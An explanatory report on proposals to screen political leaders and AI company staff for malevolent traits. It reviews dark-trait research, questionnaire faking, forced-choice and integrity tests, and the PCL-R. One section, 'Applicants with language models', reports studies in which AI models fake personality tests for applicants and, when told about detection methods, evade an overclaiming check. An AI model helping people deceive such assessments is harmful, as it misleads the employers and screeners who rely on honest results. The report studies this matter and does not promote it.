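# Screening political leaders and AI developers for malevolent traits

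## What malevolence means and why anyone would screen for it

Screening for malevolence means testing people for psychopathy, sadism and related traits before they take control of something that could do great harm, such as a government or a company that builds very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). For now it is mostly a proposal. Most elected and appointed government posts require no personality test, and researchers have studied psychopathy mainly in prisons. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) made the case for screening that later writers build on.

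In this report, malevolence means a strong and lasting readiness to harm or exploit others, for gain or pleasure. It is not a diagnosis, and it does not include ordinary selfishness or a single cruel act under pressure.

### The dark tetrad and the dark factor

Psychologists usually measure malevolence through four overlapping traits, the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a habit of manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, together with a cynical view of others and indifference to morality. A manager high in this trait might keep a private file of colleagues' embarrassing remarks for use in some later dispute.
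- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a hunger for admiration and a feeling of entitlement. A narcissistic minister might take credit for an official's work and then sack the official for mentioning it.
- Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and, in most definitions, impulsive or antisocial conduct. Someone high in it might swindle a friend out of a pension and feel nothing on learning that the friend has lost the house.
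- Sadism is enjoyment of other people's suffering. A guard who goes on hurting a prisoner after the prisoner has confessed, because the guard likes it, is behaving sadistically.

Many studies leave out sadism and call the other three traits the dark triad.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the rest. In 2018 Moshagen and colleagues proposed that the traits share a statistical core, the dark factor or D, much as scores on different mental tests share a general factor of intelligence. They describe this core as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, at others' expense or even for the sake of hurting them, while holding beliefs that justify doing so. D is a convenient summary, but it does not fully capture any single trait, according to *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the nature and measurement of dark traits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark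 Triad and Work Behaviors* also found the triad traits related but distinct enough to study separately. Two people with the same D score can differ in ways that would matter in office. One may lie for advantage but take no pleasure in anyone's pain, while the other enjoys it.

All of these traits are matters of degree. *When it's not safe to be me*, a study of managers and their staff, explains that psychopathic traits exist at low levels in the general population and that only extreme levels or combinations meet a clinical definition. *What is malevolence?* draws on a dataset of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries who completed a 16-item questionnaire on D. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% would take one punch if somebody they disliked got two. Agreeing with a survey item is very different from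 hurting someone, and some respondents were surely joking, but with numbers this high it is hard to see malevolence as confined to a small, separate group.

Any count of "psychopaths" therefore depends on the cutoff and the instrument used. Sanz-García and colleagues, whose 2021 analysis the same essay reports, pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 7.9%. When they included only studies that used the PCL-R, a 20-item checklist that a trained assessor scores from an interview and records, the estimate was 1.2%. *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) cites estimates of 0.6% to 1.2%.

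### Screening, vetting and the vocabulary of tests

Screening means giving everyone in a group the same test, such as a questionnaire for every candidate in an election, to find the few who have a trait. Vetting means investigating one person's record, ties and conduct before granting a post or access, for example by interviewing a nominee's former spouse and reading the nominee's psychiatric records. Screening usually costs less per person, but vetting can uncover conduct that the person would never report.

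A test of either sort must be reliable and valid. A reliable test gives much the same result when someone repeats it or when another assessor scores it. A valid test measures what its users think it measures. A test based on the size of a person's handwriting, for example, might give the same result every week and still be useless for measuring cruelty.

Suppose that 200 people take a test for a trait that 20 of them have. The base rate, the share of the group who have the trait, is 10%. The test flags 16 of the 20 people with the trait, so its sensitivity is 80%. It clears 162 of the 180 people without the trait, so its specificity is 90%. The 18 people it wrongly flags are false positives. Of the 34 people flagged in total, 16 have the trait, so the test's positive predictive value is 47%. If the trait were rarer, the positive predictive value would be lower even if sensitivity and specificity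 stayed the same, which is a serious problem for any attempt to test politicians.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off score. A lower cut-off catches more people with the trait but also wrongly flags more people without it. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on one cut-off. It is the chance that a random person with the trait scores higher on the test than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.8, the test ranks about eight in ten such pairs correctly.

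Studies of leaders more often report correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. By a common convention, 0.1 is weak, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong.

### The 2020 argument

Althaus and Baumann first argue that people high in Machiavellianism and narcissism should be especially common among those who compete for high office, because these traits often bring an obsession with power or fame. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four tetrad traits were associated with a stronger motivation to attain power, most strongly narcissism and psychopathy. Some people with these traits do gain power. Althaus and Baumann's examples include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot.

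The essay draws on biographies and histories to describe how Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, Mao enjoyed watching it, and Hitler had the deaths of the 1944 plotters filmed so that he could view them repeatedly. These men presided over the Great Terror, the Great Leap Forward, the Second World War and the Holocaust. The essay infers a link between the malevolence of autocrats and the number of people who suffer under them.

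Althaus and Baumann caution that correlation does not establish cause, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better. They also note that hindsight may lead historians and journalists to find signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. This second problem is serious because the list of cases starts from the catastrophes, so it leaves out callous rulers who did little damage. Althaus and Baumann partly answer it by pointing to autocrats with milder records, such as Gorbachev and Atatürk, whose personalities seem to have been more benevolent. But people judge those personalities partly by the records, so the comparison has the same weakness.

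The concern extends to "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking, so a malevolent person in charge of developing such AI would be more likely to ignore warning signs. Such a person might also be more willing to make threats and carry them out. A sadist could use advanced technology to cause suffering on a scale no earlier tyrant could manage. In the worst case, a dictator with obedient AI, and perhaps with technology that prevents death from old age, would rule permanently. Althaus and Baumann call the specific scenarios speculative. They are also only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broader dangers, such as war and totalitarianism, and describe the evidence for this as fairly weak.

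Why not rely on existing diagnoses? People mostly receive one because they are in distress or because they have committed a crime, and a callous person with good self-control may avoid both. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who combines cruelty and lack of guilt with low impulsiveness is probably more dangerous than someone who is cruel and reckless. Palmen arrives at a similar portrait of the psychopathic leader, with high self-control, boldness and a need to dominate, although she built it by reviewing earlier research and did not test leaders herself. Nor can the public count on spotting such people. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Truman got the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements. (Statesmen sometimes say such things for diplomatic reasons, as the essay notes.)

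Interviews and questionnaires, the usual instruments, do little to detect a clever liar. Althaus and Baumann therefore conclude that researchers should try to develop "manipulation-proof" measures, whose results the person tested cannot easily control. They compare such tests to security clearances. Many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao early on, but without objective evidence, their accusations could be dismissed as slander. With a trusted test result, everyone would have known that these men were malevolent, and known that others knew it too.

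The conclusion holds only under demanding conditions. The test would have to be valid and hard to fake, institutions would have to use it, and the public would have to believe the result. Althaus and Baumann accept that any imperfect test will label some harmless people malevolent and miss some dangerous ones. They add that governments could use the label against political opponents, and that testing may discriminate against people for traits they cannot change. They still consider the research promising, because a good test could make a difference even if only a few companies or government departments used it.

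### Do dark traits help people reach power?

The idea that psychopaths are especially common at the top of organisations has been popular since 2002, when Robert Hare, the psychologist behind the PCL-R, remarked that some of them are in the boardroom. Some figures seem to support the idea. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, against 4.5% overall. *What is malevolence?* also reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D than German students did, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is a large gap, but it comes from a six-item self-report measure, and students are an odd comparison group for people running for office.

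Pooled studies show a more modest link between psychopathy and leadership. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) is a meta-analysis, which combhines results from earlier studies, and it covers 92 independent samples. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, and Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". The tendencies had a weak negative correlation with being effective as a leader and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, in which a leader inspires and develops followers.

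Even the weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader depends on how leadership is measured. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* points out that the link appears when researchers count the leadership positions a person has held, but disappears when they ask peers who leads informally. The link also differs by sex. Among men, psychopathic tendencies were weakly associated with becoming a leader and being effective. Among women, they had almost no association with becoming a leader and were associated with being less effective, which Landay and Harms interpret as a double standard. They also suspect that there is an optimal level of these tendencies, because a little boldness helps a leader make hard decisions but too much recklessness does not.

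Results for the other traits vary. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to emerge as leaders, which their extraversion accounts for, but are no more effective than others once in charge. The newest large analysis of Machiavellianism, by Marbut, Harms and Credé, pooled 163 samples with 510,925 participants and found no consistent advantage. According to Dolan (2025), in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, people high in the trait were about as likely as anyone else to get leadership roles and to seem effective to their bosses.

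The effects on how leaders treat the people below them are larger. In the same study, Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variance in followers' ratings of their relationship with the leader (a correlation of roughly 0.7 in magnitude) and more than a quarter of the variance in abusive supervision. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, based on 24 samples with 5,498 people (plausible range 0.30 to 0.58). Sui and Ma (2026) found that all three triad traits predict workplace bullying, psychopathy most strongly, although results varied greatly between studies. Some of these numbers may be too high. The Machiavellianism data relied heavily on subjective ratings, and an employee who detests a manager may judge both the manager's character and conduct harshly.

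Psychopathy is also associated with poorer work. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, reports that people with more psychopathic traits performed their tasks less well, helped colleagues less and did more to damage their employers. Most of the effect came from the impulsive and hostile side of psychopathy. Althaus and Baumann worry chiefly about the cold and patient side, so this only partly supports their concern. An older summary from the British Psychological Society also noted that psychopathy had less effect on work outcomes among people in authority.

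Two problems limit what we can infer about presidents or the heads of AI companies. First, *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of the dark triad in organisations, finds that most studies survey people once and rely on their own answers, so it is hard to tell whether a trait led to a career or the career shaped the trait. Second, findings about ordinary managers may not apply to heads of state. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) tried to address this by estimating psychopathic traits in 42 US presidents from historical experts' ratings, but that method has its own difficulties. Nearly all the other figures come from Western democracies, and *What is malevolence?* cautions that an autocracy may select so strongly for ruthlessness that rates in the general population hardly matter.

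### The rival explanation: institutions and ideology

Many scholars would look for the causes of atrocity in circumstances and ideology rather than in a leader's character. Where the rule of law collapses, people unwilling to betray or kill are at a disadvantage, so the situation determines what kind of person wins power. Power may then corrupt whoever holds it. Experiments such as Milgram's, in which ordinary volunteers obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, show how far circumstances can push people who are not malevolent. Fascism, violent communism and religious fundamentalism gave millions of followers reasons to take part in atrocities. Althaus and Baumann grant much of this, and write that such ideologies have plausibly affected history far more than individual personalities have.

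Althaus and Baumann first reply that tens of millions of people already work against extremism and for stable institutions, while hardly anyone works on malevolent personalities. That may be a good reason to fund research on personality, but it has no bearing on what caused the atrocities. They also argue that leaders bend ideologies to their own purposes. Khrushchev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did much less harm. This suggests that personality mattered, but Khrushchev also governed a different country, where the party elite had just lived through the purges and had strong reason to prevent another round. Althaus and Baumann also note that people with dark traits are drawn to violent ideologies, and that psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, so it would be strange if it played no part in killing on a larger scale. But mass killing requires thousands of willing or obedient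 participants, and a leader's character does not explain why they take part.

The two explanations are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Institutions largely determine how much a leader's character can matter, and Althaus and Baumann make their claim most firmly for autocracies, where one person makes many of the decisions. Testing leaders before they take office cannot detect cruelty that develops only after years in power, whereas courts, elections and term limits restrain rulers without anyone measuring their personalities. Testing would add most where those restraints are weak, but rulers there can refuse to be tested.

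## Questionnaires and how applicants fake them

Researchers usually measure dark traits with self-report inventories, in which people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. The score is the sum or average of the ratings. Inventories are inexpensive and work fairly well when people have no reason to lie, but candidates for high office obviously do.

### From answers to a score

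*Screening for Dark Personalities* (Paulhus, Buckels and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Short Dark Tetrad, an inventory of 28 statements, seven for each trait. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. The score for a trait is the sum of its seven ratings, according to the University of Coimbra's notes on the Portuguese version. Someone who answers the sadism statements with 2, 1, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 1 scores 14, on a scale from 7 to 35.

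That number means little without a comparison group. Suppose the group averages 15, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 5. A score of 14 is then ordinary, and a score of 25 is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of the group if the scores follow a bell curve.

Paulhus and colleagues dropped sadism statements about hurting people physically because the answers overlapped too much with psychopathy. The remaining statements lean towards enjoying violence from a distance, in films or sport. One is about the excitement of watching a fist fight. Dropping the others helps researchers tell the two traits apart, but someone screening ministers would care more about the dropped statements. Men scored about one standard deviation higher than women on sadism, so a single cut-off would flag far more men.

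Some questionnaires specifically measure psychopathy. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (TriPM), by Christopher Patrick, has 58 statements and gives separate scores for boldness, meanness and disinhibition (poor impulse control). One meanness statement describes being untroubled by the sight of another person in pain. The separate scores are useful here because Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are callous but self-controlled. Such people would score high on meanness but low on disinhibition, so a total score could miss them.

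The HEXACO inventory covers six broad dimensions of normal personality. One of them, Honesty-Humility, combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as one about being tempted to pass counterfeit money if there were no chance of getting caught. Agreeing with that statement counts against honesty, so the scorer reverses the rating, turning a 5 into a 1. Low Honesty-Humility overlaps heavily with the dark traits, and Paulhus and colleagues favour a model that places all four dark traits under low Honesty-Humility.

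### What the scores predict when nothing is at stake

People admit a surprising amount in anonymous surveys. About 3% of those who took the questionnaires at DarkFactor.org gave sets of answers that, according to *What is malevolence?*, would be concerning in someone with significant influence over transformative AI. The same essay cites several studies in which people high in dark traits were at least partly aware of them, contrary to the old clinical view that psychopaths cannot see themselves as others do.

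These answers are related to how people behave. Earlier sadism questionnaires predicted internet trolling, cyberstalking, online bullying and revenge (reviewed by Paulhus and colleagues). In the laboratory, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) found that people who scored high on sadism were more willing to kill bugs. *Who Lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 experiments in which about 5,000 people could gain by lying, and found that people low in Honesty-Humility cheated more. Some of the links with everyday behaviour are probably overstated, because the same person often reports both the trait and the behaviour. None of this research shows how a high scorer would behave in command of an army or a large AI company.

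Even a sincere answer can be wrong. Some narcissists believe they are unusually caring and would describe themselves that way. Stricter checks for lying cannot catch these errors, but ratings by acquaintances can help.

### How much applicants fake

Psychologists first studied faking by asking people to answer a questionnaire honestly, then asking the same people or a second group to make the best possible impression. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) pooled such experiments. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, compared real job applicants with non-applicants. Both papers report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

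| Trait | Viswesvaran and Ones: told to look good, separate groups | Birkeland and colleagues: real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Extraversion | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Applicants fake less than they could, and they mainly inflate the traits they think the job requires. But comparing applicants with non-applicants can mislead, because the two groups may really differ in personality. Studies that test the same people twice avoid this problem. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* pooled 20 such studies and still found that people exaggerate their good qualities when applying. ITB's *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives figures for applicants of about 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion,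 which are larger than those of Birkeland and colleagues.

Averages also don't show how much faking varies between applicants. *Do applicants fake?* contacted people after they had applied for a job and asked them to retake the same test honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants. If 40% of applicants fake and the average rise across all applicants is 0.45 standard deviations, the average faker's score rises by about 1.1 standard deviations (0.45 divided by 0.4). On a test of dark traits, a shift of that size would take someone from 2.5 standard deviations above the average down to 1.4, below a cut-off of 2.

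This is only a rough guide, because the pooled studies measured ordinary traits, not dark ones. The shift on dark traits may be larger, because applicants can more easily tell which answer an employer wants to a question about enjoying other people's pain than to one about extraversion.

Faking also makes scores less useful. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025) found that, in matched studies, personality tests had a correlation of 0.27 with outcomes at work when little was at stake and 0.12 when a job was at stake. Squaring these correlations shows that the tests accounted for about 7% of the differences between people in those outcomes when little was at stake, and about 1.4% when a job was. The gap was much smaller in unmatched studies (0.17 against 0.13), which included far more people but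 compared less similar tests and jobs.

*Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) concludes from the research that faking makes personality tests less valid, but that they still have useful predictive power. That may be good enough for an employer filling 500 sales jobs, because a test slightly better than chance helps over that many hires. A party choosing one leader gains much less from such a test, and the candidate it most needs to screen out may be among the best at faking.

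Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, describe two camps in the dispute over whether faking matters. One argument for tolerating it is that a good faker has read the situation well, which is a useful skill in many jobs. In screening for malevolence, this argument becomes a reason not to tolerate faking, because skill at giving a false impression is part of what screeners are trying to detect.

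### Lie scales and overclaiming

The oldest way to detect faking is to include statements that almost nobody can truthfully agree with, such as "I have never stolen anything." A person who agrees with many of these statements scores high on a lie scale, also called an impression-management scale, and the tester discounts their other answers.

*Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe, explains why lie scales work poorly. People who are conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable also score high on them, so the tester may penalise an applicant for having these good traits. Several studies found that using lie scales to correct personality scores either did not improve predictions or made them worse.

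Overclaiming questionnaires ask applicants which people, places or things on a list are familiar, and include some that do not exist. Claiming to know an invented economist suggests a willingness to exaggerate. But overclaiming also rises with cognitive ability, according to the Hogrefe review, so the method could reject clever applicants who are honest. *Liar! liar! (when stakes are higher)*, by Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, examines its use in hiring because earlier results on whether it detects faking were inconsistent.

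Both methods can at best show that someone's answers deserve caution. They cannot recover the person's honest answers, and a candidate for office who fails a lie scale could reasonably object that it does not identify a specific lie.

### Forced-choice tests

A forced-choice test makes it harder to claim every virtue at once. The applicant sees two or more statements that sound about equally good and has to choose between them. Consider this pair:

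- A: I keep promises even when breaking them would pay.
- B: I stay calm when plans collapse.

On an ordinary questionnaire, a dishonest applicant gives a 5 to both the statement about honesty and the one about calmness. On a forced-choice questionnaire, the applicant must choose one statement and give up credit for the other trait.

The scoring treats each choice as a contest between two traits. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, set out a version with seven degrees of preference. With only two options, and if both statements reflect their traits equally strongly, it reduces to:

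chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (honesty − calmness) / √2

Honesty and calmness are measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant who is very dishonest (−1.5) but calm (+1) has an x of −2.5 / 1.41, or about −1.8, and when answering truthfully chooses A only about 15% of the time. Over many pairs, the applicant's choices reveal the low honesty.

A single pair cannot show a person's overall level. Someone who is both honest and calm chooses A half the time, and so does someone who is neither. Counting choices has the same flaw, because every applicant's trait scores add up to the same total. Test makers therefore combine many pairs, covering several traits, in a statistical model that estimates each trait separately.

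If the post involves public money, or if everyone knows that the test screens for malevolence, a clever applicant chooses the statement that suggests honesty every time and accepts a poor score for calmness. Statements that are equally attractive in general may not be equally attractive for this post. A test maker could respond by pairing two dark statements, such as one about cheating a friend and one about enjoying a rival's humiliation. The applicant must then pick one, but the choice mostly shows which tendency is stronger, not whether either is strong enough to be worrying. This seriously limits the test's ability to measure the dark factor, the core that the dark traits share.

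Forced choice is still among the better defences against faking. Okada and colleagues cite three meta-analyses in which people faked less on forced-choice tests than on ordinary rating scales. These tests do not stop faking altogether, and they are harder to build and score.

### Conditional reasoning tests

Conditional reasoning tests hide their purpose by looking like logic tests. A problem might state that fewer staff came in late after a firm hired a new supervisor, and ask for the most reasonable explanation. Two of the four answers are illogical. The other two make sense: the supervisor arranged better shifts, or the staff feared what the supervisor would do to them. Lawrence James, who developed the method, reasoned that aggressive people justify their conduct by seeing the world as hostile, so they find explanations like the one based on fear more sensible.

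James and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.44 between the aggression test and behaviour. Berry, Sackett and Tobares (2010) later pooled a wider set of studies and found a correlation of only about 0.16 with misconduct at work. LeBreton and colleagues (2007) found that people could not fake the test when they thought it measured reasoning, but could once they knew its purpose. That makes it a poor choice for screening politicians, because a government could hardly require the test by law and also keep its purpose secret, and any candidate with a good adviser would find out.

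### Commercial integrity tests

Employers have long bought integrity tests to predict theft and other misconduct. Overt tests use direct questions about past wrongdoing and attitudes to dishonesty. Others use less obvious personality statements, such as ones about thrill-seeking or trouble with authority.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) pooled 665 correlations and estimated that integrity tests correlate 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) included only studies that met stricter standards and estimated 0.15. In their analysis, studies by test publishers averaged 0.27 and studies by others averaged 0.12. Ones and colleagues objected that the newer analysis had excluded too much of the evidence.

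Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores correlated more strongly with misconduct (0.32), which is closer to malevolence than job performance is. But the result depended heavily on how misconduct was measured. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own behaviour and 0.15 when the information came from employers' records. Records miss a lot of misconduct, so 0.15 may be too low. The 0.42 is inflated because a person who admits theft on a test will probably also admit it in a survey. The studies also mostly concern pilfering, absence and similar misconduct, and someone who avoids these may still be willing to imprison opponents.

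### Applicants with language models

Applicants used to need some understanding of the job and of what each statement measures to fake their answers well. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now supply that understanding. The Hogrefe review cites surveys in which 29% to 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI in recruitment tests.

In *Can a computer outfake a human?* (2023), Phillips and Robie had four AI models fake two personality tests and compared them with students. GPT-4 faked the easier test better than 99.6% of the students on average, and the harder one better than 91.8%. Most of the other models had trouble with the harder test. In a second study (2024), they found that forced-choice tests made of whole phrases were harder for the models, and that the models did worse on integrity than on traits such as conscientiousness.

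*Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports a less dramatic result from two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently beat the humans. When it was told about the detection methods, its impression-management scores barely changed, but it claimed less knowledge of things that do not exist, so the overclaiming test no longer meaningfully distinguished it from people.

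Okada and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, and answered both honestly and to make a good impression. On rating scales, all 45 comparisons (nine models, five traits) showed a significant shift towards the more desirable answer. When the models had to choose between closely matched statements, only 4 of the 45 did. However, these forced-choice scores matched the invented personalities somewhat less well than the ratings did, perhaps partly because the 60 statements gave 60 ratings but only 30 choices between pairs.

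These studies measured ordinary traits. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the dark triad, with about 1,000 multiple-choice situations for each trait. The prompts described a setting but didn't ask the models to fake. When the setting was a job at a psychological treatment centre, all seven models gave fewer psychopathic answers than in a neutral setting, and most gave fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic ones. When it was a senior leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees, most models gave more Machiavellian and narcissistic answers than in the neutral setting. An applicant who pastes the job description into a model may therefore get answers adjusted to suit the job without asking for them. If the employer seems to want someone ruthless, those answers may even make the applicant look more Machiavellian and narcissistic.

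The models do not always guess correctly what an employer wants. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), researchers gave models a professional hiring questionnaire for software engineers, and the answers differed sharply from the company's preferences. All of these experiments tested models alone or against people told to fake. A real applicant would combine a model's advice with knowledge of the employer, and might do better than a model or a person alone.

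For a few important posts, an examiner can ban devices and watch the candidate take the test. This stops live help but not rehearsal. A candidate who has practised with an AI model for a month can still present a consistent, modest and pleasant character.

### The trade-off between noise and gameability

Jamie Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, took up Althaus and Baumann's call for hard-to-fake tests and suggested using them on political candidates and staff at AI companies. William McAuliffe, who had worked on the problem for his doctorate, replied that he had once been hopeful about behavioural tasks and analysing people's writing but had become much more pessimistic.

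McAuliffe objected that measures which are harder to game are also much noisier, meaning that chance and irrelevant influences affect the result more. A questionnaire with a known bias may therefore still predict an individual's behaviour better than these measures do. Reducing the noise might require something as invasive as collecting everything a person has written online without permission. McAuliffe also argued that the field is not neglected, because psychologists already put considerable effort into reducing faking.

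McAuliffe is right if the hard-to-fake tests are noisy enough, which researchers can measure for any particular test. Suppose that a perfect measure of callousness would correlate 0.40 with serious misconduct. Noise multiplies this correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.81 would therefore reach 0.36 when people answer honestly (0.40 × 0.9). If it lost as much under pressure as the tests in the matched studies by Loy and colleagues, it would fall to 0.16. A hard-to-fake test with a reliability of only 0.25 would reach 0.20, slightly better than the questionnaire under pressure, but one with a reliability of 0.10 would reach only 0.13.

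Clare Diane Harris, another researcher, agreed in the same discussion that self-reports are useless or worse for screening. She would keep them for anonymous research, where people have less reason to lie, to study questions such as how dark traits relate to fanatical beliefs. For screening, she proposed combining several hard-to-fake measures with unrelated errors, including measures of bodily responses. She acknowledged that many of the effects found so far are small and that no single measure would be enough.

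On cost, she argues that the tests need not work for millions of applicants, because few people hold posts in which malevolence could be catastrophic. An expensive test might be worthwhile for those posts even if no ordinary employer would pay for it. Money can also reduce noise by funding repeated tests. In the example above, averaging six independent repetitions of the test with a reliability of 0.25 would raise the reliability to about 0.67, and the correlation with misconduct from 0.20 to about 0.33. Repeating a questionnaire does not help in the same way, because a determined faker gives the same false answers each time. But repetition removes only random error. If shyness or a medicine makes someone score as callous, it will probably do so all six times.

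## The Psychopathy Checklist and what it shows outside prison

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) lets an assessor check what people say about themselves against written records, which a questionnaire does not. Robert Hare developed it for prisoners and forensic psychiatric patients, and psychologists often call it the gold standard for measuring psychopathy. Nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from prisons, secure hospitals and courts, so there is little evidence on how well it would work for politicians or executives, who differ greatly from the people Hare designed it for.

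### Scoring an assessment

The assessor first interviews the person about topics such as school, work, relationships and crime, following a prepared outline but free to press for detail. The assessor then reads the files, which for a prisoner include court papers, prison reports and earlier psychiatric assessments. The files can contradict the interview. For example, someone might say they left a job on good terms when the employer's file shows they were fired for forging expenses.

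Next, the assessor rates 20 items based on the person's whole life. An item scores 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it clearly applies, so the total runs from 0 to 40. Researchers usually treat 30 or more as psychopathy. *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues, 2020) calls this cutoff arbitrary, because most research finds no natural boundary between psychopaths and other people. Male offenders average about 22, and about 15% of them reach 30.

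Eighteen of the items form four groups, called facets. The interpersonal and affective facets make up factor 1, which covers manipulation and callousness. The lifestyle and antisocial facets make up factor 2, which covers impulsiveness and rule-breaking. The last column of the table shows the scores of an invented government minister who lies fluently, has ruined several colleagues without regret and blames them for it. The minister is also patient and hard-working, and has never been in trouble with the police.

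| Facet | Items | Maximum | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulation | 8 | 8 |
| Affective | Lack of remorse; shallow emotions; callousness; refusal to accept responsibility | 8 | 8 |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; living off others; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 | 1 |
| Antisocial | Poor self-control; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; breaking the terms of a release; many types of crime | 10 | 0 |
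| None | Promiscuity; many short marriages or similar relationships | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 18 |

The minister gets every point for factor 1 and still scores below the average male offender. An impulsive burglar with full marks on every item outside factor 1 would have 24 points, and would need only 6 of the 16 points for factor 1 to reach the cutoff. Yet Althaus and Baumann worry most about people like the minister, who score high on factor 1 and low on factor 2. An examiner could set a separate cutoff for factor 1, but assessors agree least about its items.

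### Agreement between assessors

Researchers measure agreement between assessors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For male offenders, the PCL-R manual reports 0.86 for a single assessor's score and 0.92 for the average of two assessors' scores. These figures come mostly from research, where assessors have good training and no stake in the result.

Agreement is lower in court. DeMatteo and colleagues describe 29 US cases in which two experts scored the same sex offender for a hearing on whether to confine him as a "sexually violent predator". Agreement was 0.58. Prosecution experts gave scores of 30 or more in nearly half the cases, compared with fewer than a tenth for defence experts. In 14 of 23 similar cases from Texas, the two scores differed by more than 6 points, which measurement error alone should cause less than 5% of the time.

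Raters can disagree much more in single cases. Two experts testified at the 2001 sentencing of Quintin Jones, whom a Texas jury condemned to death for murder. One gave him a score of 31, higher than about 88% of male prisoners, and the other gave him 9.5, higher than about 8%. The psychologist John Edens described the discrepancy in a 2021 affidavit written at the request of Jones's lawyers.

When opposing experts give different scores, the client may have influenced the scores, or a lawyer may simply have chosen an expert known for scoring high or low. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out the second explanation with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four offenders from extensive case files. Each expert first spent 10 to 15 minutes with a lawyer, who posed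 at random as the head of either a public defender service or a prosecution unit. The experts believed the work was real.

For three of the four offenders, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave clearly higher PCL-R scores, by 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. A randomly drawn pair of prosecution and defence experts has a more than 20% chance of differing by over 6 points on the same offender. Most of these large gaps favoured the side that each expert thought was paying. Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that the team was surprised at how easily it found the effect. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when he later asked the participants who was most open to such bias, they usually named people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners,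 and older experts suspected younger ones.

A political party that hired an assessor to clear its own candidate could expect a similar bias. A neutral office that appointed two assessors and averaged their scores would reduce this bias, and the PCL-R manual already recommends averaging.

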